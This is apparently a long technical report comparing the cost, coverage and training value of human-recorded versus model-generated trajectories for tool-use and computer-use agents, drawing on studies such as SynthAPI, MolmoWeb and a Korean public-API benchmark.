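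Agent runs can be expensive. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an October test of computer-use agents, puts the average run at $1.60 at list prices, before any discounts for repeated input. Averages for individual models range from $0.26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3, and depend more on the price per token than on the number of steps. The automated judges and simulated users together cost only about 6 cents per run.

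That kind of checking is light compared with the verifier described in *VeriCUA* (2026), which investigates an attempt with tens of model and tool calls, about ten times as many as a judge that reads the trajectory once. If SimSAT used a check like that, at ten times the price of one 8-cent verdict, its cost per usable trajectory would rise from $1.15 to about $1.90, which may be worth paying for a refund agent.

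### What expert work costs

Professional work can pay much more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train models, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's listings in January ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and that the company claimed an average of $86 on its website. Mercor also said there that it paid out about $2 million a day, roughly half of what The Star reported in August.

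Barber and Denain found that developers pay $200 to $2,000 for a task. At Mercor's average rate, that would buy between 2 and 23 hours of work, before the supplier takes its margin or pays reviewers. One founder had heard of $20,000 tasks but called them rare. Two founders said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

Environments cost extra. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copied website and about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, that adds $100 or $1,500 per task. Models can build simpler environments for far less. In LOGIGEN, it costs about 17 cents for a model to write a policy, the database tables and the rules the database enforces, or 25 cents after allowing for a 68.5% success rate. An agent can call the resulting database, but it has no Slack-like interface to click through.

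A model can attempt a $1,000 task many times, so the task's price is a fixed cost in the formula, whereas a 91-cent recording is a single example. Comparing the two prices therefore doesn't show that experts cost a thousand times as much. With 64 attempts at $1.60 each and a 30% success rate, the developer gets about 19 demonstrations for a total of $1,102, or $57 each. At a 2% success rate, it can expect only one or two, at an average of about $860 each.

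Those prices are very high for demonstrations, but most buyers want the tasks for reinforcement learning, where failed attempts are also useful. A $1,000 task adds about $3 per attempt if a developer uses it five times with 64 attempts each time, as Mechanize assumed when it estimated the computing cost at $2,400. The industry as a whole also spends more on computing than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite reports that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and that OpenAI's computing for research and development would cost about $19 billion in 2026.

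AgentSynth's price of 10 cents per task also needs careful reading, because it counts six heavily overlapping tasks from each trajectory. Xie and colleagues derive these tasks by summarising the trajectory's first one, two or more parts, so the longest task contains all the others.

### Spending $30,000 both ways

Suppose a developer has $30,000 for desktop trajectories of about 20 actions, and either route needs $5,000 of software. Rearranging the formula gives the number of usable trajectories:

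number accepted = (budget − fixed costs) × share accepted / (production + checking)

Human annotation would cost $1.50 per recording at AgentNet's pace of ten recordings an hour, its implied wage of $9 an hour and its 60 cents per recording for reasoning, assuming the wage bill covers review. AgentNet kept 22,625 of its 24,095 uploads (94%) after review. At the same cost and acceptance rate, the developer would get about 15,700 usable trajectories.

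At Fara-7B's cost of $1 to generate and check each attempt, the developer would get 12,500 usable trajectories if half the attempts passed, about the same share as in SimSAT. Human annotation is slightly cheaper in this example, but a small change in the wage or the acceptance rate would reverse the result.

| Hourly wage | Usable recordings for $30,000 | Acceptance rate at which generation matches this |
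|---|---|---|
| $2 | 29,400 | None, even at 100% |
| $9 | 15,700 | 63% |
| $25 | 7,600 | 30% |
| $86 | 2,600 | 10% |

When experts are paid $86 an hour, models need to succeed only one time in ten to break even. But tasks worth an expert's time usually take much longer than six minutes. Doubling the number of actions about doubles the time a person needs, while a model needs twice as many calls and also has twice as many chances to fail.

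If a model has an independent chance r of getting each action right, and each action costs c, a usable trajectory of n actions costs

c × n / rⁿ

In the example, c is 5 cents and r is 96.6%, which gives a 50% success rate over 20 actions. The table shows what happens as tasks get longer, leaving out fixed costs and assuming that 94% of human recordings still pass.

| Actions | Human, $9 an hour | Human, $86 an hour | Generated |
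|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.60 | $9.80 | $2 |
| 40 | $3.20 | $19.60 | $8 |
| 80 | $6.40 | $39.10 | $64 |

The available evidence suggests that the formula is too optimistic for older models, even though real models can recover from some mistakes. When Xie and colleagues had a pipeline based on GPT-4.1 invent each task in one go and then carry it out, it succeeded on 64% of tasks with 5 to 10 actions and 11% of those with 20 to 30. The success rate halved about every seven actions, compared with every 20 in the table. Current models should do considerably better.

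SimSAT shows that the format of the calls also affects cost. Agents that wrote Python could put a whole loop of calls into one step, while those that used JSON had to make each call separately. Running out of steps caused about a quarter of the failures in JSON but almost none in Python. At the same stage prices, a usable trajectory costs about $1.26 in JSON and $1.01 in Python.

Developers can also build a long task from short ones. AgentSynth checks each short task before proposing the next, and its success rate fell only from 65% for tasks of about 5 actions to 52% for tasks of about 45. The drawback is that the model invents the long task one step at a time. In one case, a teenager preparing to confront a parent about fossil fuel investments reads an article, lists greener funds in a text file, and then types the numbers 200 and 20 into a spreadsheet to start a pivot table.

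## Covering thousands of rarely used APIs

ToolLLM covers about 16,000 APIs. Ten demonstrations for each would make 160,000 tasks. At ten tasks an hour, the pace of AgentNet's annotators, recording them would take 16,000 hours, or about eight people working full-time for a year. A large developer could easily afford that. The number of APIs alone is therefore a weaker argument for generated data than its supporters suggest.

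The number of API combinations is a greater obstacle to coverage than the number of APIs. An agent that can look up an order and book a courier still has to learn to pass the address from the first call to the second. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n APIs, so 16,000 APIs form about 128 million pairs.

| What to cover | Examples | Hours at ten an hour | Cost at $1.50 each | Cost at $8 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
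| 16,000 APIs, ten times each | 160,000 | 16,000 | $240,000 | $1.3 million |
| 58,915 distinct operations, ten times each | 589,150 | 59,000 | $880,000 | $4.7 million |
| 1.3 million public tools, ten times each | 13 million | 1.3 million | $20 million | $104 million |
| 128 million pairs, once each | 128 million | 12.8 million | $192 million | $1 billion |

The lower price comes from AgentNet, for recorded clicks with added reasoning, and the higher one comes from API-Bank, for dialogues with hand-written calls. Ten an hour is probably too fast for hand-written calls. Synthetic generation would also be expensive. At SimSAT's $1.15 per usable trajectory, one example for every pair of APIs would cost $147 million, and the same APIs form about 680 billion groups of three.

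Most pairs of APIs, such as one for ferry timetables and one for product returns, are not useful together, and it is hard to find the useful pairs without examining them all. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,318 functions, which gives about 5.4 million ordered pairs in which the output of one function might feed the other. Having a model judge them all was infeasible, so a search for similar descriptions picked at most 25 candidates for each function, and the model judged only those.

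The same shortcut would reduce the 128 million pairs to at most 400,000 links, which people could demonstrate in 40,000 hours. But when Kim and colleagues ran the links their model had approved, only about half worked. A program can try thousands of doubtful links and discard the failures, whereas an annotator would spend much of their time on links that don't work.

### Changes, accounts and specialists

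APIs also change. If a fifth of the 16,000 changed their inputs in a year (an assumed rate), people would have to redo 32,000 demonstrations. Generated examples go out of date just as quickly, but the developer can replace them by rerunning the pipeline, provided the new documentation is accurate.

Systems that require an account are hard for both people and models to cover. An outside annotator can't log in to a ferry company's booking system, and neither can a pipeline like TOUCAN's, which dropped every server that required credentials. The company's own staff can log in, but recording them raises the privacy problems that Meta ran into. A developer can avoid logins by building a simulation, but this requires a good description of the real system.

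The need for specialist knowledge limits human annotation more directly than cost does. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, 16,000 hours would cost only $1.4 million, but the developer would have to find people who know each API. Annotation projects tend to cover software that annotators already know. Wang and colleagues, for example, filled AgentNet's list with popular programs. The video demonstrations of desktop work in *CUA-Suite* (2026) needed a team of about 70, and the paper reports that every annotator had at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field.

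Models can replace some of this expertise if specialists have already built it into software. In *6GAgentGym*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to manage mobile networks, where writing sequences of tool calls by hand takes deep knowledge. They started with 3,000 runs of a standard network simulator, which a teacher model turned into tasks and tool calls. The teacher then wrote 50,000 more trajectories. Running the simulator for every step would have taken too much computation, so the team trained a small model to imitate it and used that model to check the new trajectories. Engineers had built the simulator, but none had to demonstrate the work. A model has much less to start from when a rarely used API has no simulator and little documentation.

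### How far human demonstrations carry to new apps

If an agent can apply what it learned on one API to another, it doesn't need ten demonstrations of each. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) has the most careful measurement of this for human data, though it studied phone apps. For its AndroidControl dataset, 20 annotators spent a year recording 15,283 tasks. They chose the apps themselves and covered 833, including less popular and regional ones.

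The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google model, on samples of different sizes, then tested it on new tasks from the same pool of apps and on 64 apps that were not in the training data. The score is the percentage of individual steps where the model chose the annotator's action or an equivalent one.

| Demonstrations | Familiar apps | Unseen apps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 1.2 |
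| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 11.9 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 12.3 |

Small samples helped equally on both kinds of app, presumably because they taught things that all apps share. Larger samples increasingly taught the model about the particular apps in its training set. The gap between the two kinds of app was much smaller when the instructions also spelled out each step, such as "set the hours to 6". It was then 4.7 points with the full training set. The model could click and type fairly well in an unfamiliar app but had trouble working out which steps the app required.

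A step-by-step score also understates how far the model was from being useful. To finish a five-step task 95% of the time, an agent needs to get about 99% of its steps right, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and Li and colleagues extended that line to project that reaching 99% would take 2 million demonstrations on familiar apps and 150 million on unseen ones. At the pace of their 20 annotators, collecting 150 million would take nearly 10,000 years.

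This projection extrapolates more than ten thousandfold beyond the data and concerns a single older model. It may even be too low for that model, because on unseen apps each tenfold increase in demonstrations added about 11 points up to 1,000 demonstrations and only about 6.5 after that. Current models know far more about apps before this training, so its totals no longer apply. The widening gap is the more lasting result, because it suggests that extra examples from the same apps are an inefficient way to prepare an agent for new ones.

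*HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes how dataset builders have moved from purely manual annotation to mixed sources with automatic checks, but it still lists coverage as an open research question.

### More tools or more examples

Experiments with generated data support spreading the examples over more tools. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 373 real tools from finance, biology, medicine, academic research and general use. It reversed the usual order of generation by having a model call the tools first, after which another step wrote a question that the results answered. Every task therefore had a known answer and at least one way to reach it, which isn't guaranteed when a model writes the question from documentation.

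Training on these tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter student model's scores by an average of 22 points across nine tests with unfamiliar tasks or tools. In controlled comparisons, increasing the variety of the training data helped more than increasing the amount, even when the more varied set was a quarter of the size. Student models trained only on web search and browsing improved little on specialised tools and sometimes got worse, apparently because they kept repeating the same search routine.

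Variety can also make small datasets competitive. In *Beyond Quantity*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected groups of related tools from 30,000 tool definitions to cover as many functions as possible. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model and averaged its scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and the three parts of τ²-bench.

| Training data | Trajectories | Average score |
|---|---|---|
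| None | 0 | 41.5 |
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | 42.8 |
| Simia | 5,000 | 45.3 |
| TOUCAN | 5,000 | 45.9 |
| Varied set | 500 | 49.0 |
| Varied set | 5,000 | 52.5 |

On BFCL alone, training on the APIGen-MT and Simia data made the model worse. The choice of tools explains only part of the varied set's success. When the team dropped only its method for selecting tools, the BFCL score with 500 trajectories fell from 36.7 to 34.7, still well above the original 29.4. The pipeline also favoured different kinds of reasoning and longer chains of calls.

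Training in more software environments also improves performance, but the gains shrink as environments are added. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a similar slowdown on a much smaller scale, with a bigger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. New environments usually bring new tasks, so these results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar tools from that of more training examples.

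### SynthAPI's generated apps

In October 2026, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple published *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, which describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the number of tools from that of the number of tasks. Their pipeline, SynthAPI, let them vary the two independently.

The team chose eight categories of app by hand, including shopping, finance and messaging. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated everything else without internet access. For each app, it wrote a name, a description and a list of user actions, such as "Initiate a return". It then designed the database and wrote the API functions in Python. These functions could access the data only through four operations (create, read, update and delete), so the software kept a record of every change.

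A SynthAPI task has four parts, all written by the same model:

- An instruction, usually one or two sentences long.
- A verifier, which inspects the database.
- A starting database, with the records the task needs and extra ones as distractions.
- A solver, which is a program that completes the task through the same API functions.

For Dana's return, the starting data would include her order and the blue kettle, along with other orders and kettles. The solver can read the whole database in advance, so it would know that the kettle is item K-20, while the agent would have to find this out. The pipeline runs the verifier twice. It must fail on the untouched database and pass after the solver has finished. This removes impossible tasks and checks that pass when nothing has been done. It can't catch errors when the verifier and solver misread the instruction in the same way, for example if both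 treat the white kettle as the one to return.

The pipeline produced 458,752 tasks and 64 apps with 10,472 APIs, 6,266 of which can change data. At ten tasks an hour, people would have needed about 46,000 hours to demonstrate them all. The teacher model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the team kept the first success. The team then fine-tuned 849 student models, with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on different selections from this data. It tested them on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI apps, in a total of 1.8 million runs.

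When there were few tasks, concentrating on a few apps worked better. The 9-billion-parameter student did best with eight apps when it had 64 to 512 tasks in total, and with all 64 apps when it had 4,096 or more. Szot and colleagues suggest that spreading a few examples over many apps leaves too few per app to teach any one set of tools well.

The starting data showed a similar pattern. With up to 512 examples, giving each instruction a single database worked best. Beyond 4,096, it was better to have fewer instructions and set each one in four databases, so that the student saw the same return with different orders and customers. Increasing the number of distracting records also helped most when there were many tasks.

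### The scaling law

To predict the result of any mixture, Szot and colleagues fitted a formula with four inputs. A is the number of apps, T the number of instructions per app, S the number of starting databases per instruction, and D the amount of data in each database, counted in batches. The total number of tasks is A × T × S. The predicted score is

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A · S · D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

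P is a normalised score that is 0 for the student before training and 1 for the best result any of the trained models reached. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is S-shaped, rising slowly when z is very negative, rising fastest around z = 0, and levelling off when z is large.

The first factor is a ceiling that depends on the variety of apps, databases and distractions, and adding instructions can't raise it. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of apps adds c₁ inside the function. The second factor is the share of the ceiling that the student reaches, which rises with the number of instructions per app. The exponent ν adjusts the shape of that rise, and c₀ and b₀ set the starting points.

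The fitted values for the 9-billion-parameter student are c₀ = −0.25, c₁ = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With one database per instruction and two batches of data, they give:

| Total tasks | Division | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 apps, 64 tasks each | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 apps, 8 tasks each | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 apps, 512 tasks each | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
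| 4,096 | 64 apps, 64 tasks each | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

An eightfold increase in tasks adds 0.20 with 64 apps but only 0.05 with eight apps, where the student is already close to its ceiling.

The team fitted the formula without the quarter of training runs that used the most computing, then used it to predict the results of those runs. Some used 16 times as much computing as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706, about six times as large, for a formula based only on the total number of tasks. This is strong evidence that the makeup of the data matters, at least within this pipeline.

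The formula has limited generality. It treats apps, databases and distracting records as interchangeable, so it predicts that doubling the distracting records in each database helps as much as doubling the number of apps. The team fitted it separately for each student size, and ν was 20 for the smallest and 0.05 for the largest, so the formula can't predict how a larger student would respond. It also compares mixtures with equal numbers of tasks rather than equal costs, although a new app, unlike a new instruction, requires the model to write and connect many functions (the median app has 144).

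### Two recipes for 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues tested the formula's advice with two datasets of 32,768 tasks. The plain recipe had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, one database per instruction and moderate clutter. The varied recipe had all 64 apps but only 128 instructions each, with four databases per instruction and more clutter. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the plain recipe and then for the varied one. (ASTRA-Bench is a test of personal assistants with 27 APIs.)

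| Test | 4B student | 9B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder part | 38.4 → 45.0 | 53.0 → 56.2 | 73.8 → 74.1 |
| BFCL, several turns | 44.9 → 48.8 | 47.5 → 49.9 | 59.6 → 61.5 |
| ASTRA-Bench, hardest tasks | 71.1 → 72.3 | 74.2 → 75.5 | 77.3 → 79.3 |
| Four new SynthAPI apps | 51.3 → 56.0 | 56.0 → 63.0 | 64.0 → 68.0 |

The varied recipe did better in all twelve comparisons, but its advantage was smaller for larger student models. Averaged over the three outside tests, the advantage was 3.9 points for the smallest student, 2.3 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. On AppWorld, it was only 0.3 points for the largest student. A larger model's earlier training probably covered enough kinds of software that it needs less variety from this training.

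On ASTRA-Bench, the largest student scored 80.2% before training and slightly less after training with either recipe. It improved to 82.3% only when the team trained it on the full dataset four times. For a developer with a strong model, whether this kind of training helps at all may matter more than the choice between 32 and 64 apps.

SynthAPI also leaves out much of what makes rare APIs hard. Each task uses a single app. There is no customer to answer questions, so Dana would have to put everything in her first message. The databases contain little long text, such as email threads, and the eight categories are everyday ones that are well covered in any model's training data. The experiments used only fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning for every mixture would have cost too much. The team repeated part of the analysis on SimSAT's data and again found that using more apps became better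 as the number of tasks grew, but only up to 1,024 tasks.

Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the tasks in the median app used only 51% of its tools, leaving the rest without a single example. The students still improved on unfamiliar apps, so they must have learned something more general than how to call particular functions.

### Korean public services

Korea's public APIs are an example of a neglected domain. They cover subjects such as company filings, motorway traffic and laws, and their descriptions are in Korean. Data rules increasingly require public institutions to run open models on their own computers, so they cannot use the strongest commercial models. Kim and colleagues at the IT company LG CNS connected 2,318 working functions from ten platforms and had experts write 145 test tasks.

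In one task, the agent has to calculate the percentage by which yesterday's share price was above the lowest price to which a company's convertible bonds could adjust. To do this, it has to find the company's code in the filing system, use it to look up the bond issue, and get the closing price from the stock exchange. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong commercial model, solved 47% of the tasks on a single attempt.

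No expert wrote the training tasks. A model proposed links between functions, such as using a company code from one as the input to another, and a program tried them on the live services. It recorded successes and failures for every link and gradually favoured the reliable ones, while still trying some that it had rarely tested. A mismatched input counted heavily against a link, but a timeout counted only a little because the server may just have been busy. After 100 rounds, the program had removed 10,174 links, and the rest had an average success rate of 62.7%, compared with 50.2% at the start.

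Models then turned working chains into questions. Many of these services return hundreds or thousands of records, which most pipelines aren't designed to handle. If a call returned up to five different values, the next step used each one, and if it returned more, the pipeline added a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the largest. After filtering, 1,781 tasks remained.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
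|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 17.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 27.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reinforcement learning | 30.9% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 44.8% | 56.6% |

After training, the 9-billion-parameter student performed almost as well as an untrained model three times its size. Quality control contributed about as much to performance as the rest of the data combined. The 4-billion-parameter student scored only 24.2% when its training set still contained faulty tasks, such as questions that revealed their own answers.

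Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning drew on the same 1,781 tasks, with a much larger Qwen model as the teacher for fine-tuning. Either method produced most of the single-attempt gain. The difference was larger for success within four attempts, where fine-tuning added 5 points and reinforcement learning added 16. Kim and colleagues think a model learns too little from a single recorded solution when a task has several valid routes and calls often fail. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because fine-tuning could use only the tasks the teacher had solved.

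The training also helped with three platforms that the team had kept out of the training data. The test includes 31 tasks that depend on these platforms. The smaller student solved 9 of them within four attempts before training and 16 afterwards. That is only seven more tasks, but the improvement was at least as large as on the test as a whole.

People still had to choose the platforms, turn the official documentation into callable functions, handle access keys and write the test, but nobody had to demonstrate any of the training tasks. Experts spent their time on 145 test questions instead of thousands of recordings. The study didn't include models trained on human demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred of those would have worked as well. The public services can also change at any time, so some tasks may stop working.

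### Giving the agent the documentation

A developer could also skip training on rare APIs and let the agent look up each one's documentation when needed. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested this on CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short programming tasks that each require one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They called an API rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times.

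Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94% of the common APIs and 39% of the rare ones. Smaller models did worse on rare APIs, often calling functions that didn't exist. The models are old, but the comparison shows how strongly they relied on having seen an API before.

The documentation worked very well when the model got the right page. A small coding model, StarCoder2-3B, went from 42% valid calls to 87% with a short description and a list of inputs. The full documentation raised this only to 89% and was about seven times as long. Finding the right page was the harder part. With a search tool that found it half the time, GPT-4o had these rates of valid calls:

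| When GPT-4o saw documentation | Common APIs | Rare APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 38.6% |
| Always | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| Only when its first attempt looked doubtful | 94.2% | 55.4% |

Retrieving the wrong documentation page badly hurt performance on common APIs, because the model relied on it over what it had learned in training. Jain and colleagues avoided this by looking up documentation only if the model's first attempt named a nonexistent function or the model assigned that attempt a low probability. Even then, nearly half the calls to rare APIs were invalid. The test was also lenient, since it counted a call as valid if it had the right form, even if it would have returned the wrong result.

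*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) found larger relative gains with less common programming libraries, where retrieving the documentation increased correct use by 83% to 220%. The study advises developers to include varied code examples in their documentation. In effect, this asks people who know an API to write a few demonstrations that all later readers can use.

SynthAPI more recently measured what documentation can do without training. All of its student models, trained or not, could list the available tools and read their descriptions. With that help alone, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved 61.5% of AppWorld's harder tasks but only 20.0% of the tasks in the new SynthAPI apps. After training with the varied recipe, it solved 74.1% and 68.0%, respectively. The smallest student in the comparison improved from 14.7% to 45.0% on AppWorld's harder tasks and from 0.3% to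 56.0% on those in the SynthAPI apps.

Some of the gain on the new apps must come from learning SynthAPI's own conventions, such as the rule that an agent fails if it does the work correctly but forgets to declare the task complete. The gain on AppWorld is harder to explain that way, because another team built it. In a similar case from the Korean study, an untrained agent read only the first page of a multi-page reply and answered from that. An agent can learn from a function's definition that a page number exists, but it can learn the habit of checking for a second page from other APIs. This may be why training on unrelated tools helps so much with new ones.

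Developers can also use documentation to train an agent. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) describes MAGE, a system that uses an application's manual to adapt a desktop agent to that application, with no human demonstrations. Each application took an average of 46.6 hours on three Nvidia H100 chips and about $38 in model calls. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent (an assumed price), that is nearly $390 per application, the cost of about 260 recordings at AgentNet's rate. This is reasonable for software that an agent will use every day, but for a tool that it may call twice a year, reading the manual when needed is much cheaper.

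Both approaches depend on complete, up-to-date documentation, which many private APIs lack. Dana's agent could not learn the warehouse's unwritten rule on serial numbers from a generated example or the manual. Someone who knows the rule has to supply it, but adding one sentence to the function's description could be enough.

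## Human, generated and mixed trajectories compared on the same tests

Generated trajectories can be cheap and cover many tools but still be poor training data. When researchers have compared models trained on human and generated data, those trained on generated data have mostly done better, sometimes by a wide margin, but the two datasets usually also differed in ways other than their source.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

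Suppose Dana's shop wants to know whether its clerks or a teacher model give better lessons in handling returns. Four things should be the same on both sides:

- The tasks. Clerks and model handle the same requests, with the same records in the database. Otherwise one set may just contain more requests like those in the test.
- The number of trajectories. A set ten times as large may win through size alone.
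- The student. A model that has already practised on returns has less to learn, and its old habits may clash with the new examples.
- The format. Recorded clicks are poor preparation for a test of function calls, however skilful the clerks were. The reasoning text that goes with each action should match too.

If a clerk takes 20 steps to process a product return and a model takes ten, the clerk's trajectory supplies twice as many training actions. Human and generated sets can therefore match in number of trajectories or in number of steps, but rarely in both. Researchers also normally discard the teacher model's failures, so if they compare only the tasks that both sides completed, they leave out the returns that the model couldn't handle, which are the ones for which the shop most needs a clerk.

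### 2,700 browser tasks, done by people and by a model

*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this standard. The team, led from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, trained browser agents that see each web page only as a screenshot and reply with a short thought and an action such as a click.

Crowdworkers recorded the human demonstrations with a Chrome extension that captured screenshots and their clicks, scrolls and typing. Each task came as a checklist, such as going to the Walgreens site, searching for coffee, filtering for the Lavazza brand and for pickup, and opening the best match. A person reviewed every recording, and workers revised or repeated those that failed review.

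The main teacher for the generated trajectories was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which read the page's accessibility tree instead of screenshots. The tree numbers every button and link, and the model gave the number of the one to click. Software saved a screenshot at each step and converted the number into a screen position, so the student received both kinds of trajectory in the same form. A judging model removed failed attempts.

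For the matched test, the team collected 2,700 trajectories each way, using the same task instructions. It also compared everything it had at the time. The scores are success rates in per cent. (DeepShop is a test of online shopping research.)

| Training trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 human | 35.4 | 9.0 | 19.8 |
| 2,700 generated | 53.0 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
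| 28,000 human | 27.8 | 13.2 | not reported |
| 106,000 generated | 67.8 | 22.0 | not reported |
| 134,000, both together | 68.5 | 21.4 | not reported |

When the same student model was trained on the same number of trajectories for the same tasks, generated trajectories gave better results than human ones on all three tests. The advantage was smallest on DeepShop, the only test that the team had not imitated when creating tasks.

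Training on 2,700 human trajectories produced a higher WebVoyager score than training on 28,000. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues mixed each set of 2,700 with other data from their collection, MolmoWebMix, whereas they describe the 28,000 as "human only". The collection also contains generated trajectories and millions of exercises in finding buttons and reading screenshots. Scores from the two experiments therefore can't be compared. Both sets of 2,700 were mixed with the same extra data, so it doesn't obviously make the matched test unfair. It may still have suited one set better, since the team built the screenshot questions and most of the button exercises from the generated runs.

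The full-size comparison is much less even, with nearly four times as many generated trajectories as human ones, but size can't fully explain the results. The student trained on a hundredth of the combined data, or about 1,340 trajectories if the cut was proportional, scored 44.5 on WebVoyager, well above the 27.8 from 28,000 human trajectories. On Online-Mind2Web it scored 11.7, slightly below the 13.2 from the human set.

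The choice of tasks may explain why WebVoyager stands out. Some generated trajectories came from hand-written task templates that focused mainly on WebVoyager's websites. The hand-written templates for crowdworkers covered everyday uses such as travel, recipes and job searches. Both the human and generated sets also included tasks that models wrote in imitation of WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The matched test mostly avoids this problem because its two sets use the same instructions.

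### Why the crowdworkers' recordings taught less

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore, especially on unfamiliar websites, and so record detours that a student model then copies. The trajectory lengths fit this explanation, since human trajectories in the final collection average 20.8 steps and those from the single Gemini agent average 11.4. If the matched sets had similar averages, the human set contained about 56,000 actions and the generated set about 31,000, so training on the human set gave worse results even though it had more actions to imitate.

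The test's step limit also puts agents that take long routes at a disadvantage. The full-size runs, and probably the matched ones, stopped the agent after 30 steps. The Gemini teacher's score on WebVoyager rose from 74.4 to 85.6 when it could take 100 steps instead of 30. A student that learned from 21-step routes is likely to run out of steps more often than one that learned from 11-step routes, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

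Successful model trajectories also contain many bad steps. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *WebSTAR*, collected 13,338 successful attempts by an OpenAI computer-use model and had another model, o4-mini, grade every step. It judged fewer than half of the steps correct. A student trained on all 97,000 steps averaged 29.9% on WebVoyager tasks, while one trained on only the 46,000 steps judged correct averaged 39.6%. Filtering human recordings the same way might help as much. OpenCUA did something similar, using Claude to mark wrong or redundant steps so that training would skip them. MolmoWeb's reviewers checked that people had finished their tasks and that the recordings were accurate, so a recording could pass with unnecessary steps in it.

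The team's other explanation is that the accessibility tree gave the teacher a clearer view of the page than a person gets by looking, because it names every control, including those whose purpose isn't obvious from the picture. This could have hurt the student's training, since the student sees only the screenshot, which may not show why the teacher acted as it did. Apparently the benefit of direct, consistent routes outweighed that.

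The teacher wrote its reasoning as it worked, but the reasoning in the human trajectories was added afterwards. Gupta and colleagues list the style and quality of this added reasoning among the possible causes of the human set's weak results. When He, Chawla and colleagues added reasoning to finished trajectories, success on a single attempt fell in five of six comparisons, by up to six points, while success within four attempts rose in all six. MolmoWeb's comparison uses single attempts, so added reasoning could explain part of the human set's deficit, though it is unlikely to explain all 17.6 points on WebVoyager.

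The generated set may also have had an advantage on WebVoyager because the team used that test's judge both to choose which generated trajectories to keep and to score the students. But Online-Mind2Web uses a different judge, and the generated set's lead was proportionally largest there.

MolmoWeb's tasks limit how far its result applies to demonstrations by people who know the job. The instructions for inventing the crowdworkers' tasks ruled out anything that needed a login or personal information. A task such as finding coffee on a pharmacy's website requires no unwritten knowledge, and the worker may never have used the site before. The clerk in Dana's shop, by contrast, uses the same returns system every day and knows about the serial numbers. MolmoWeb is good evidence against paying crowdworkers to record ordinary browsing, but it provides very little evidence about the value of demonstrations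 from someone like her.

### Equal numbers but different tasks

Generated data came out ahead even more clearly in an older study, for reasons that have little to do with how well people performed. In *Synatra*, Ou, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model turn wikiHow tutorials into imagined action sequences and write the web pages the user would see. They also gave the model real web pages and had it invent a task and the steps leading up to each page. They ran none of these actions on a working website.

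Training a 7-billion-parameter student on 9,000 of these generated steps raised its score on MiniWoB++, a test with very simple pages, by 17.8 points. Training the same student instead on 9,000 human steps in the same format, taken from the recorded web tasks in Mind2Web, raised the score by 4.0 points. On WebArena, the student scored zero before training, zero after training on the human steps, and 4.6% after training on the generated steps.

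The student trained on human recordings may have scored zero because the recordings lacked examples of how to finish a task. An agent in WebArena has to issue a stop action when it has finished, together with the answer if the user asked a question. The human recordings did not specify when to stop and included no tasks that required an answer in words. Ou and colleagues added generated examples of stopping and answering to the human data, but the student trained on this mixture still did worse than the one trained on generated data alone.

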